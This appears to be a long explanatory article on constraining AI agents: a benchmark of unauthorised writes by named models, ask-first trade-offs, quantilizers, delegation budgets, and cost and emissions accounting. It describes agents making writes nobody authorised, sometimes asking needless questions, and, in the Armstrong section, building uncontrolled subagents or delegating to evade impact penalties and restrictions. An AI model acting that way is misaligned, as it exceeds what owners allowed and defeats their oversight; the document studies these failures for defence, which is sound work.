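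The eleven models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since replaced most of them. Each model attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. The models met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2 percent. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised write.

Of the 252 runs behind the 12.8 percent, 192 come from 45 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan when Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the authorisation set is empty and any write is a violation. These tasks also have no goal conditions, so the software counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1 percent) included an unauthorised write.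 This is the better estimate of how often an agent does the job it was given and also makes a change nobody asked for.

The table gives the share of all runs with unauthorised writes for each kind of task.

| What makes the task risky | Example of an unauthorised write | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | Forwarding one of two matching emails without asking | 38.8% |
| Extra work looks helpful | Commenting on a linked ticket | 11.0% |
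| Another object looks like the right one | Replying to a similar email from a different sender | 7.8% |
| A change affects other people | Sending outside partners new invitations after moving a meeting | 6.5% |

The models guessed in more than a third of the ambiguous runs despite instructions to ask. The rate was also higher for targets connected to other records. It was about 22 percent when the target belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting, and 21 percent when related records existed in another tool, compared with 9 percent for isolated targets.

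The rate of unauthorised writes ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Models with similar success rates can differ widely on this measure. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6 percent, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5 percent and DeepSeek in 23.9 percent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of unauthorised writes may be low partly because it often stops to ask questions. On tasks with a clear request, it stopped to ask an unnecessary question in 17.3 percent of runs, more than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 2.6 percent and had the highest success rate, but it made unauthorised writes more than twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

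### Where reasonable people would draw the line

The comment on the linked ticket counts as a violation only because the authorisation set leaves it out. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore recalculates the results under three more lenient rules. The last column gives the rank correlation with the original order of the models, where 1 means the same order.

| Rule | Runs with unauthorised writes | Rank correlation |
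|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed writes and minimal bookkeeping | 15.2% | n/a |
| Forgive more kinds of bookkeeping | 15.2% | 1.00 |
| Forgive any extra write to an object the agent may already change | 13.3% | 0.96 |
| Count only writes visible outside the workspace | 7.6% | 0.83 |

The choice of rule affects whether a model is judged good enough more than it affects how models rank. An owner who tolerates violations in up to 10 percent of runs would reject the average model under the first rule but accept it under the last.

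Three volunteers also judged whether the user had authorised 106 of the writes, without seeing the software's verdicts. They could answer yes, no or unsure. On 28 writes, there was no majority for yes or no. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the software 72 times. In all six disagreements, the majority would have allowed a write that the software flagged, so the default rule is somewhat stricter than ordinary judgement.

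The count itself is still reliable, because once somebody has written the authorisation set, anyone who runs the software on the same log gets the same result. People can disagree about what belongs in the set, but the owner and the user can settle that before the run. With an impact measure, people may still disagree about the weights after the damage has happened.

### The price of asking first

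Telling agents to ask for confirmation reduces unauthorised writes but leaves more tasks unfinished. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two extra instructions with three models on 115 tasks (all 45 ambiguous ones and 70 clear ones with connected records). One instruction was to stop and ask before any write that was visible outside the workspace or went to a target the user hadn't named. The other was to list all intended writes before making them.

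The published success rates include the ambiguous tasks, which count as successes automatically. The last column below removes them.

| Model | Extra instruction | Runs with unauthorised writes | Goal met, all 115 tasks | Goal met, 70 clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18.3% | 95.7% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Ask first | 5.2% | 79.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | List writes | 13.0% | 91.3% | 86% |
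| Kimi K2.5 | None | 25.2% | 93.9% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Ask first | 12.2% | 80.0% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.5 | List writes | 20.0% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | None | 24.3% | 97.4% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Ask first | 7.0% | 84.3% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | List writes | 13.0% | 95.7% | 93% |

Asking the user first reduced unauthorised writes by 52 to 71 percent. The success rate fell by 13 to 17 percentage points over all the tasks, but by 21 to 27 points on the clear ones, which are the only ones an agent could fail. Most of these failures probably happened because the test ends when the agent asks a question, as nobody is there to answer. In an office, the user would reply and the agent would carry on. The user would then answer roughly one extra question for every four or five clear tasks, which is tolerable for emails to clients but tiresome for routine calendar changes. Listing the writes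 lowered the success rate less, but the drop in unauthorised writes was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Even with the instruction to ask first, 5 to 12 percent of runs contained unauthorised writes, because a model can fail to follow an instruction. An owner can instead put the check into the software that runs the tools, which would compare each write with the authorisation set and refuse any that isn't in it. Unauthorised writes would then fail even if the model attempted them. The check would also refuse any necessary write that the owner forgot to include, so the owner would need to specify the set carefully.

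### Choosing at random from trusted actions

An authorisation set treats all permitted actions alike, but an agent that searches them for the highest score may pick one that no sensible person would choose. If the score is the number of tickets closed, the agent may close tickets without solving anything. *Quantilizers* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proposes limiting how hard the agent searches.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted set of actions, each with a probability, such as the actions a company's staff take and how often they take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, measured by probability, and chooses at random from those according to their original probabilities. For any cost *c* that is never negative,

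expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1 / *q*) × expected cost of the trusted set

To prove the bound, let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted set and *p*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the best fraction *q* makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before, so *p*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*) / *q* for every action. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and summing over all actions gives the bound.

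Suppose a company has records of 10,000 equally likely ways its staff handled a complaint, and these caused an average of $2 of harm each, or $20,000 in total. With *q* = 0.01, the agent chooses at random from the 100 with the highest scores. In the worst case, those 100 caused all the harm, and the agent causes an average of $200, 100 times the staff's average. If a single action caused all the harm, an agent that always took the highest-scoring action could cause $20,000 every time.

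Nobody has to know which actions are harmful, or even what kind of harm to look for. The same factor of 100 applies to lost files, angry customers and anything else that can be counted from zero upwards. The owner only has to believe that 100 times the staff's usual harm would be tolerable. A larger *q* gives a tighter bound but makes the agent more like an average employee, and at *q* = 1 it just imitates the staff.

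The bound doesn't hold for a net cost, in which benefits cancel harms. If half the trusted actions lose $1,000 each and the other half save $1,000 each, the average cost is zero, and so is the bound of 100 times that average. The agent could still choose only actions that lose money. As with carbon credits, the owner has to count the harms before subtracting anything.

### Unsafe sets and repeated choices

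The guarantee weakens as disastrous actions become more common in the trusted set. If one trusted action in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses a disastrous one at most 1 percent of the time. If one in 100 is disastrous, the bound is 100 percent, so there is no guarantee.

Logs from existing agents would make a poor trusted set, because even the most careful model in SABench made unauthorised writes in 5.5 percent of runs. A quantilizer trained on that model's behaviour would need a *q* of at least 0.5 to guarantee a rate no higher than 11 percent, which leaves little room to improve on the model.

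A trusted set of actions can also be safe for people but unsafe for agents, because it covers each action on its own and not many agents taking it at once. An employee can look up a customer record a few times an hour without trouble, but a thousand agents doing so in the same minute could bring down the database.

Repeated choices weaken the bound when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose an agent is clearing disk space. Staff doing this job delete the main copy of a database in 1 case out of 100 and, independently, its backup in 1 case out of 100, so they delete both in 1 case out of 10,000. Both deletions free a lot of space. If each one makes up exactly the top-scoring hundredth of staff choices at its step, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes both deletions every time. Losing the data is then 10,000 times as likely as it was with staff, although each choice stayed within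 its own limit of 100. Over *n* choices in a row, the probability of harm can rise by a factor of up to (1/*q*)ⁿ.

The problem doesn't arise when each choice causes a separate harm and doesn't affect later choices. For 50 unrelated complaints, the expected total harm is still at most 100 times what the staff would have caused in handling the same 50.

An owner can restore the factor of 100 for the disk by having the agent choose a complete plan in a single draw. This requires trusted records of whole jobs, which are scarcer than records of single steps. The same two deletions have a bound of 100 times the staff's rate when described as one choice and 10,000 times when described as two, so a quantilizer fails the condition that a budget shouldn't change with the description.

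Auditing a quantilizer is also harder than auditing a list. From a log of one run, an auditor can see which action the agent took, but not whether the agent drew it at random. To check that, the auditor needs the trusted set, the scores and the random number the agent used. Even if the draw was random, the bound applies only to an average, so a single unlucky run can far exceed it.

### What permitted actions can still cause

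An authorisation set passes more of the test for a well-defined budget than a measure of what the agent causes. Accountants with the same list and log reach the same figure, and software can check a write against the list before it happens. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't change the result as long as somebody compares their combined writes with one list.

A list of permitted actions doesn't limit how often the agent performs them. By SABench's definition, an agent that sent the same client twenty replies would commit no violation, because the set *W* contains each distinct write only once. The ledger-repairing agent in Churchill's account had permission to write to the billing databases, so such a list might not have stopped its 15,000 calls. The Model Spec's scope therefore needs its maximum cost and shutdown timer as well as its permitted tools.

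The list also places few limits on the content of an action. SABench records which fields an agent changed, but its authorisation check doesn't cover what the agent wrote in them. In the complaint task, a reply that promised the client a year of free service would satisfy the goal and stay within the authorisation set. An owner can prevent this by allowing only drafts, or only replies from approved templates, but this makes more work for the person who has to send the drafts or extend the templated replies.

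An agent can also use a permitted action to get a forbidden one done. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a file may still be allowed to email a colleague and ask them to delete it, and the deletion then appears in the log under the colleague's name. According to Mowshowitz, the newest Model Spec prohibits models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Software that checks only the agent's own writes can't enforce this rule, because the email is allowed.

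Other consequences involve no evasion. The agent that bought the last six cheap seats on a flight could have stayed within its permitted tools, its maximum cost and its deadline. The owner could have protected other travellers by adding another limit, such as at most two seats at the lowest fare, but only if the owner had thought of those travellers beforehand.

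## Keeping a budget intact when work is delegated

An agent can copy its permissions to subagents more safely than its budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that copying a permission to two subagents doesn't expand what anyone is allowed to do. But if the agent copies its last dollar of budget to both, they can spend two dollars. An owner who allows delegation therefore needs budget conservation, which means that total spending by an agent and all its subagents stays within the original budget.

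### The law and its proof

Suppose an agent receives a budget *B*, spends *c* itself, and grants *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₖ to its subagents. The law requires

*c* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B*

The same law applies to every subagent that delegates further. It covers each resource separately, so spare tokens can't make up for a shortage of tool calls.

For example, an agent with $10 spends $2 and grants $5 to one subagent and $3 to another. The first subagent spends $1 and grants its remaining $4 to a helper. Together, the four agents can spend at most $2 + $1 + $4 + $3 = $10.

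*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves this for delegation trees of any depth. The proof is by induction and starts with the agents that have no subagents. Each of these stops at its own cap, so it spends no more than it received. If an agent's subagents each stay within their grants, counting everything spent below them, then the agent's own spending plus its subagents' totals is at most *c* + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ, which the law keeps within *B*. Repeating this step up the tree shows that the first agent's total stays within the budget the owner issued. The proof still holds with retries as long as they draw on the same budget as the first attempt.

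Ye and Tan want all consumption to stay within one total, but their rule for an orchestrator that issues subcontracts covers only the grants, not the orchestrator's own spending. An orchestrator with $10 could grant all of it, spend another $2 itself, and bring the total to $12.

In an example from Talluri and colleagues, an orchestrator receives 30 steps, 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens. It grants three subagents a total of 30 steps, 100 tool calls and 160,000 tokens. The grants fit within the budget, but under the full law the orchestrator can't take any steps or call any tools itself.

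Before the first model call, their software goes through the planned delegations once, adds up the grants at each parent, and rejects the plan if any sum is too high. The owner learns that the grants add up to too much before paying for any of the work. The proof assumes that each agent will keep to its grant, but the check can't show whether it will.

### Grants within the budget, spending above it

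Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 topics with teams of three agents: a researcher, an analyst and a report writer. Each team had up to 100,000 tokens. They report no violations of the conservation law, meaning that the grants never added up to more than the team's budget. But one of these runs included the agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. Its overspending doesn't count as a violation because the grants themselves stayed within the team's budget.

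The overspending was possible because the monitor compares use with the budget only between calls. An agent that has used 39,000 tokens is still within its budget, so it can make another call that uses 17,000 and brings the total to 56,000.

Every agent can overshoot once in this way. If no call uses more than *m* tokens, *n* agents that share a budget *B* can use almost *B* + *n* × *m*. With 100,000 tokens and calls of up to 17,000, a single agent stops below 117,000, but ten agents could reach nearly 270,000. Splitting the work therefore weakens the cap even if the grants add up exactly. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15 percent of the budget. For a team with 100,000 tokens, that is at most 15,000, slightly less than the 16,000 by which their single agent overshot.

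Talluri and colleagues' published algorithm has a similar gap. Before each step, it checks whether the agent has used up its budget, but not whether the next step would exceed it. An agent that has made 14 of its 15 permitted tool calls passes the check. If the model then issues three tool calls at once, the software runs all three and records 17 calls.

Their proof also assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost. If costs vary, the guarantee holds only on average, and a formula gives an upper limit on the chance of a large overrun. With steps of up to 6,000 tokens, the chance of using twice the budget is at most about 1 in 67,000 for a budget of 100,000 tokens and 50 steps. For the smallest budget they offer, 10,000 tokens and five steps, that limit rises to 33 percent.

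The remedy is to set the money aside before each call. In *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), the software estimates the most a call could cost, subtracts that amount from the budget, and refuses the call if too little is left. When the provider reports the actual cost, the software returns the difference to the budget. None of 160 live test runs at different levels of randomness exceeded its cap.

Cautious estimates tie up money, however. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count first brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds one to two seconds per call. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the reply's length limit doesn't cover.

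### Sixty-three overruns

Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed budget overruns from public bug reports on 21 software projects for building agents. The worst loss was about $2,150, far less than the $47,000 lost in the loop. The counts by cause cover a larger set of 110 reports, which also includes missing features, requests for new ones, and borderline cases.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| A failed step repeats without a limit | 27 |
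| The software doesn't report costs properly | 22 |
| The text sent with each call keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies | 13 |
| The software has no spending cap | 12 |
| Delegation to several subagents multiplies spending | 11 |
| Settings meant for the provider get lost | 6 |
| Images and other media use too many tokens | 6 |

The counts are rough. When a second person sorted the same reports, agreement on the cause was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan found the reports by searching for words such as "budget" and "runaway".

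A working cap would limit the loss from most of these causes. The second is harder to limit this way, because software can't enforce a cap on costs that nobody reports to it.

Khan reproduced one of the delegation failures in an experiment. Three subagents started at the same time and shared a balance of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units. Each subagent checked the balance, found enough for its call, and started it. The software recorded spending only when calls returned, so all three calls had started before any was recorded, and the total came to 69 units, 9 more than the balance. This happened in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they show how the overspending happens but don't measure how often it occurs.

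The table compares this with safer arrangements, in which each subagent needs 31 units available before it can start.

| How the subagents hold the budget | Budget | Subagents that ran | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, recorded after each call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared, reserved before each call | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Divided into three equal parts | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided into three equal parts | 100 | 3 | 69 |

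The safer arrangements leave some of the budget unused. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but reserving 31 units for each call leaves room for only one. Dividing the 60 units gives each subagent 20, which is too few for even one call.

Reserving from a shared balance also requires a lock, which lets only one subagent change the balance at a time, and programmers can forget to add it. Khan therefore wrote a version in Rust, a programming language that can prevent a program from copying a value. If a programmer gives the same budget to two subagents, the program won't compile. This works only for agents written in Rust, and none of the 21 projects uses that language for its agents.

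### A budget of two that pays for three

Separate grants can still fail when messages get lost. In Zhu and Wang's example, an owner authorises two payments, and a coordinator grants one each to subagents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives. The controller, the software that manages the grants, waits, assumes that A has failed, and refunds A's grant. B receives the refunded grant and uses it to make a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments when the owner authorised two.

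The table follows the same events with and without the refund.

| Event | Left, with refund | Paid, with refund | Left, no refund | Paid, no refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends its request, and the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The controller stops waiting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B tries to pay again | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
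| A's payment goes through | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Each grant seemed correct when the controller made it, yet three payments went out on a budget of two. Waiting longer before the refund wouldn't solve this, because the controller can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. Numbering the requests doesn't solve it either. The number lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice, but B's second payment is a new request with its own number.

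Zhu and Wang's repair is to keep uncertain spending charged to the budget. Their ledger puts every unit into exactly one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

Units in transit are on their way to another agent. Reserved units are for an action the software hasn't sent yet, and uncertain units are for an action it has sent but doesn't know the outcome of. After A's reply is lost, one unit is spent and one is uncertain, which adds up to the two issued.

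An uncertain unit can become available again only with proof that the payment didn't happen and no longer can. The payment system therefore has to block the old request before issuing this proof. If a signed receipt shows that the payment did happen, the ledger records the actual charge as spent and returns any remainder. If neither the proof nor a receipt arrives, the owner can leave the unit as uncertain or write it off permanently.

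Counting an unconfirmed payment as spent can tie up money for a payment that never happened. If a purchasing agent with $500 sends a $200 order and gets no reply, it has only $300 to work with until somebody finds out whether the payment went through. The owner accepts that the agent can do less in the meantime to be sure that the total stays within $500.

Getting money back from a seller doesn't mean that the budget held. Zhu and Wang record such a refund as a separate action.

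The same reasoning applies when two groups of agents lose contact with each other. If each group's records show one payment left, both groups can make it. When they reconnect, both sets of records may show that nothing is left, although the groups have made two payments. Zhu and Wang prove that a shared unit can't safely remain available to both sides, so the owner has to assign it to one of them in advance.

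Delegated work can also merge, as when two subagents pass their results to the same reviewer. The reviewer can't safely add the balances they report, since both may refer to the same $10. A proof by induction over a tree doesn't cover this case, because the reviewer has two parents. Zhu and Wang's method gives every unit exactly one owner and lets the reviewer combine only units that are demonstrably different.

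This method depends on a gateway, a piece of software that every payment, message and paid call must pass through. The gateway has to enforce a maximum charge for each action, and the agent must have no way around it, such as its own password for the payment service. If nobody can enforce a maximum, the method can't guarantee a hard limit. If the ledger relies only on the agent's own reports, it may add up but not match what the agent spent.

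Zhu and Wang checked the design by using a computer to explore small cases and by crashing test programs partway through their work. The design kept to the budget in these tests, which also caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded after a timeout. The tests didn't involve real AI models or a system in everyday use, so they support the ledger's logic but don't show how often companies can meet its conditions.

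### Resource use that moves elsewhere

A gateway can't count resource use that doesn't pass through it. Climate policy has a similar problem, called carbon leakage. When one region charges for emissions, some factories lose business to competitors in regions that don't. Demand for fuel also falls in the regulated region, which lowers the world price and encourages people elsewhere to burn more. Economists measure leakage as

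leakage = increase in emissions outside / reduction inside

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. Leakage was typically between 5 and 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. At that average, a region that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes causes 14 more tonnes elsewhere, so global emissions fall by 86 tonnes. The estimates come from economic models because nobody can observe what other countries would have emitted without the policy.

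The 14 percent figure doesn't apply to agents, because an agent can replace its own work with a paid service in a single call, while moving a steelworks takes years. If a tighter cap makes an agent use 10,000 fewer tokens, but the agent instead calls a research service whose model uses 9,000, the leakage is 90 percent. If the service uses 12,000 tokens, leakage is 120 percent and the cap has increased total use. The owner can't calculate the leakage unless the service discloses its token count.

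Governments can reduce carbon leakage with a border adjustment, which charges importers for the emissions from making their goods. In Branger and Quirion's data, average leakage with such a charge was 6 percent. An agent's owner could similarly deduct a fixed number of tokens from the agent's budget for every call to an outside service. The number would be a guess, but it would keep outside calls from going uncounted, and two accountants would apply it the same way.

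### A subagent that the penalty does not cover

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong argues that an agent under an impact penalty could build a subagent to do what the penalty discourages. The argument is mainly about attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

Armstrong's example is a gridworld with a blue button and a red button. The agent earns its reward when any robot reaches the blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get the red button pressed, a proxy for its power. The agent can build a second robot from nearby parts.

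Suppose the agent's ability to press the red button is worth 0.9ᵈ when it is *d* squares away. The agent starts eight squares away, so this ability is worth 0.43. Walking past the button at a distance of one square would raise it to 0.90. The inaction baseline compares this with doing nothing from the start, so the penalty would be 0.47. But if the agent stays where it is and the second robot walks past the button, the agent's own ability remains 0.43 and there is no penalty. The second robot can therefore take a short route to the blue button that the penalty discourages the agent from taking.

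This works only if the agent can't give the robot orders. If it could send the robot to the red button, the robot's position would count towards the agent's own ability. The agent therefore has a reason to build a robot it doesn't control, an incentive that the designer of a safety measure is unlikely to want.

The penalty still places some limits on the robot. If the robot were going to press the red button, the agent could get the button pressed just by waiting, which would increase the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages the agent and the robot from pressing the button, but not from being in a position to press it.

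The stepwise baseline leaves an even larger gap. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. The agent can build a robot and program it to wait two turns and then do whatever earns the reward. Building the robot and switching it on don't change how quickly the agent could reach the red button, so these actions aren't penalized either. The agent then does nothing while the robot acts without restriction.

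Penalties for losing abilities are more robust under the inaction baseline. In another version of the example, the agent has to give its own legs to the robot, so the agent can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty. Armstrong concludes that subagents largely undermine AUP as a way to limit power, but not relative reachability, which penalises only lost options.

Armstrong objects that counting the robot's abilities as well would first need a way to identify subagents. A robot built only to roll straight ahead has no more choice about its path than a boulder the agent has pushed. Armstrong adds that an agent can avoid the penalty without a subagent. If it can stop itself from turning, for example, it can walk past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

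Readers of the post disagreed about the remedy. One considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goal, because the measure treats people and subagents alike. The same reader compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their son breaks a vase, which depends on his age and much else, and expected a reliable measure to need similar detail. Another replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was the wrong focus.

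Turner, who developed AUP, suggested using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalising only gains. A subagent that kept this penalty low would also have to keep the agent from getting better at its task, which removes much of the reason for building it. Armstrong described a way around this too, though Turner credits Ofer, another participant in the discussion, with pointing it out first. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, but not if it is finished a turn late. The agent is then equally able to do its task whether it works on the subagent or pauses, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. Turner largely accepted that an agent can evade the measure by restricting its own future actions.

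*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks low impact, measured by an extension of AUP, above the task reward, so that a large reward cannot outweigh the penalty. It also proves a limit on the probability that an agent violates any of its safety properties, even if the agent creates other agents. This approach closes Armstrong's loophole only if the low-impact measure counts what the new agents do.

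Armstrong's examples are thought experiments that require an agent to understand its penalty well enough to plan around it. But creating a subagent is now much easier than assembling a robot in a gridworld, since many agents can do it with one tool call.

A token budget still holds when an agent delegates work, because the gateway charges each call to the budget it came from, whichever agent makes it. An impact measure can do something similar if it is based on the state of the world instead of one agent's abilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein's is. A subagent's changes then count as much as the agent's own, without anyone having to identify the subagents. Their measure still has the problem that almost every action changes almost everything.

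Budget conservation covers only agents whose budgets come from the same original grant. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had acted together. Caps on individual agents don't cap a group. A thousand agents with $10 each can spend $10,000, and together they can cause serious harm even when each one's marginal effect is zero.

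## A complete budget for one agent task

A company asks an agent to find a new supplier of cardboard boxes and caps the cost of the search at $20. The agent has two subagents. One collects prices from five suppliers' websites, and the other looks into how reliably the suppliers deliver. The lead agent buys one market report, compares the suppliers and emails a recommendation to the purchasing manager.

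The company and its task are fictional. A dagger (†) marks each illustrative input, and every other input comes from a named source.

### Purpose, unit and boundary

The budget's main purpose is to stop the run before it costs more than $20. The owner also wants an estimate afterwards of the run's energy use and emissions. The functional unit is one recommendation that covers all five suppliers† and that the manager accepts as complete.

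The boundary includes the report and every model call by the three agents. The manager agreed to leave out the time spent checking the recommendation. That check takes 15 minutes† at $60 an hour†, so it costs $15, which is more than the agents spend in the run below.

### Dividing the $20

This budget uses the token prices in Anhaia's example, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. According to Llopis-Garcia, cached text costs a tenth of the reading price, or $0.30 per million tokens. New text that the provider stores for re-reading costs $3.75 per million, a price that reproduces the $0.55 sample bill Llopis-Garcia takes from Anthropic's documentation.

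The report costs $8†. The owner then works out the most a single call could cost. The software lets an agent read at most 200,000 tokens† and write at most 16,000† in one call. In the worst case, none of the text is cached and the call costs 0.2 × $3.75 + 0.016 × $15 = $0.99. All three agents could be in the middle of such a call when the money runs out, so the owner holds back $3. That leaves $20 − $8 − $3 = $9 for the agents' grants.

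| Part of the budget | Money† | Token limit† | Spent in a sample run | Tokens in a sample run† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent's model calls | $4.00 | 7 million | $1.43 | 2.82 million |
| Price subagent | $2.50 | 4.5 million | $0.87 | 1.59 million |
| Delivery subagent | $2.50 | 4.5 million | $0.87 | 1.59 million |
| Market report | $8.00 | none | $8.00 | none |
| Reserve | $3.00 | 1 million | none | none |
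| Total | $20.00 | 17 million | $11.17 | 6.00 million |

In the sample run, the lead agent makes 40 calls†. It re-reads 2.7 million cached tokens†, reads 110,000 new ones† and writes 14,000†, which costs 2.7 × $0.30 + 0.11 × $3.75 + 0.014 × $15 = $1.43. Each subagent makes 30 calls†, re-reads 1.5 million cached tokens†, reads 80,000 new ones† and writes 8,000†, at a cost of $0.87.

This mix of tokens is close to a real one. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code. Of almost a billion tokens, 94.8 percent came from the cache, and the model wrote only 0.4 percent.

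The sample run uses about a third of each agent's grant. The rest is a reserve, because token use is hard to predict. Runs of the same task can differ by a factor of up to 30, according to research cited in *TokenCast* (2026). *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive tasks also vary most from run to run. Some runs will therefore hit these limits before they finish, and the owner should run trials to find out how many.

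The owner also sets a time limit of two hours†. Ye and Tan record every run as ending in exactly one of four states: fulfilled, violated (over a limit), expired or terminated from outside. This distinguishes halted runs from finished ones. If the manager accepts four recommendations in five† and the agents redo the rejected ones without buying the report again, each accepted recommendation costs an average of $8 + $3.17 / 0.8, or about $11.97.

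This budget depends on where the software gets its counts. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main agent's log recorded only the last internal call of each subagent, so it left out nine-tenths of the subagents' tokens, with no sign that anything was missing. In the supplier task, a budget based on such a log would miss more than half the spending on model calls, so the software has to meter each subagent's calls directly.

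### From tokens to energy

Llopis-Garcia's formula, which counts a new token as 0.30 and a cached one as 0.05 of a written token, turns the 6 million tokens into

(30,000 + 0.30 × 270,000 + 0.05 × 5,700,000) / 1.339 ≈ 295,700 effective tokens

For a mid-sized model, the chips use 0.119 watt-hours (Wh) per 1,000 effective tokens, or 35 Wh for the run. Three multipliers extend this to the whole facility:

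35.2 Wh × 1.50 × 1.10 × 1.20 ≈ 70 Wh

The first covers the rest of the server and comes mainly from power readings on an eight-chip machine. The second covers idle machines and comes from Google's measurement. The third covers cooling and power conversion. Llopis-Garcia chose its value, which lies between the range of 1.09 to 1.17 that the largest cloud companies disclose and the average of 1.56 in an industry survey.

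The result is near the bottom of Bahi's range of 60 to 290 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent.

### Hardware and two shares of training

Llopis-Garcia gives figures for hardware and final training runs in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent instead of watt-hours, so the account needs a second column for emissions. At the world average of 483 grams per kilowatt-hour, the 70 Wh cause 33.7 grams of emissions. Making and transporting the servers adds 3.34 grams per million effective tokens, and building the data centre adds 1.50. Together they add 1.4 grams for this run.

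Llopis-Garcia calculates the training share by dividing the 2,040 tonnes that Meta disclosed for training Llama 3.1 70B by the number of tokens a model serves in a year. The only public figure for tokens served is OpenAI's statement that GPT-5-Codex served over 40 trillion in its first three weeks, or about 695 trillion a year at that rate. The result, 2.93 grams per million tokens, is only a rough guide because it combines one company's training with another company's traffic.

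Under the first allocation key, every token carries the same share, and the run's 6 million tokens carry 17.6 grams.

The second key is computing work, measured in effective tokens. It requires an assumption about other users' mix of tokens. In Llopis-Garcia's default mix, which has no cached text, a million tokens count as 302,000 effective tokens. If that is the average for all users, the training share is 2.93 / 0.302 = 9.7 grams per million effective tokens, and the run's share is 2.9 grams. The first key gives six times as much because most of the run's tokens are re-read. If all users re-read as much as these agents do, both keys would give 17.6 grams.

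A wider basis does have an energy figure. Llopis-Garcia estimates that all model development, including failed experiments, takes 1.5 times as much energy as answering users does, not counting idle machines. For this run, that is 1.5 × 35.2 × 1.50 × 1.20 = 95 Wh. The ratio could be from 0.67 to 2.5, which gives 42 to 158 Wh. The development figure replaces the training share.

### The inputs still missing

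Some omissions are known to be small. Data storage, the outside network and scrapping the hardware together add at most 0.71 percent of operating emissions, or about 0.2 grams, by Llopis-Garcia's location-based figures. The budget lists the suppliers' own web servers as zero because the agents open only a few dozen pages†.

The market report needs an estimate based on its price. Llopis-Garcia uses 0.1181 kilograms per euro for computer services, based on Austrian data from 2019, and multiplies spending by 0.814 to adjust for inflation up to 2025. At the 2025 exchange rate, $8 is about €7.09, so the report adds

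7.09 × 0.814 × 0.1181 ≈ 0.68 kilograms

That is twenty times the emissions from running all three agents. That figure may be far too high, because for AI services the same factor gives 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate. Nobody has made the comparison for market reports. Even if the factor is 12.3 times too high here as well, the report still accounts for 55 grams, more than the emissions from the agents' electricity.

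These 680 grams are an attributional share of what the seller's industry emits. If the report already exists, selling one more copy adds almost no emissions, so the consequential figure is close to zero.

### The totals

Each row of the table states everything its total includes.

| Boundary | Energy, Wh | Emissions, g CO₂e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 35 | 17 |
| Whole servers, with idle machines | 58 | 28 |
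| Whole facility | 70 | 34 |
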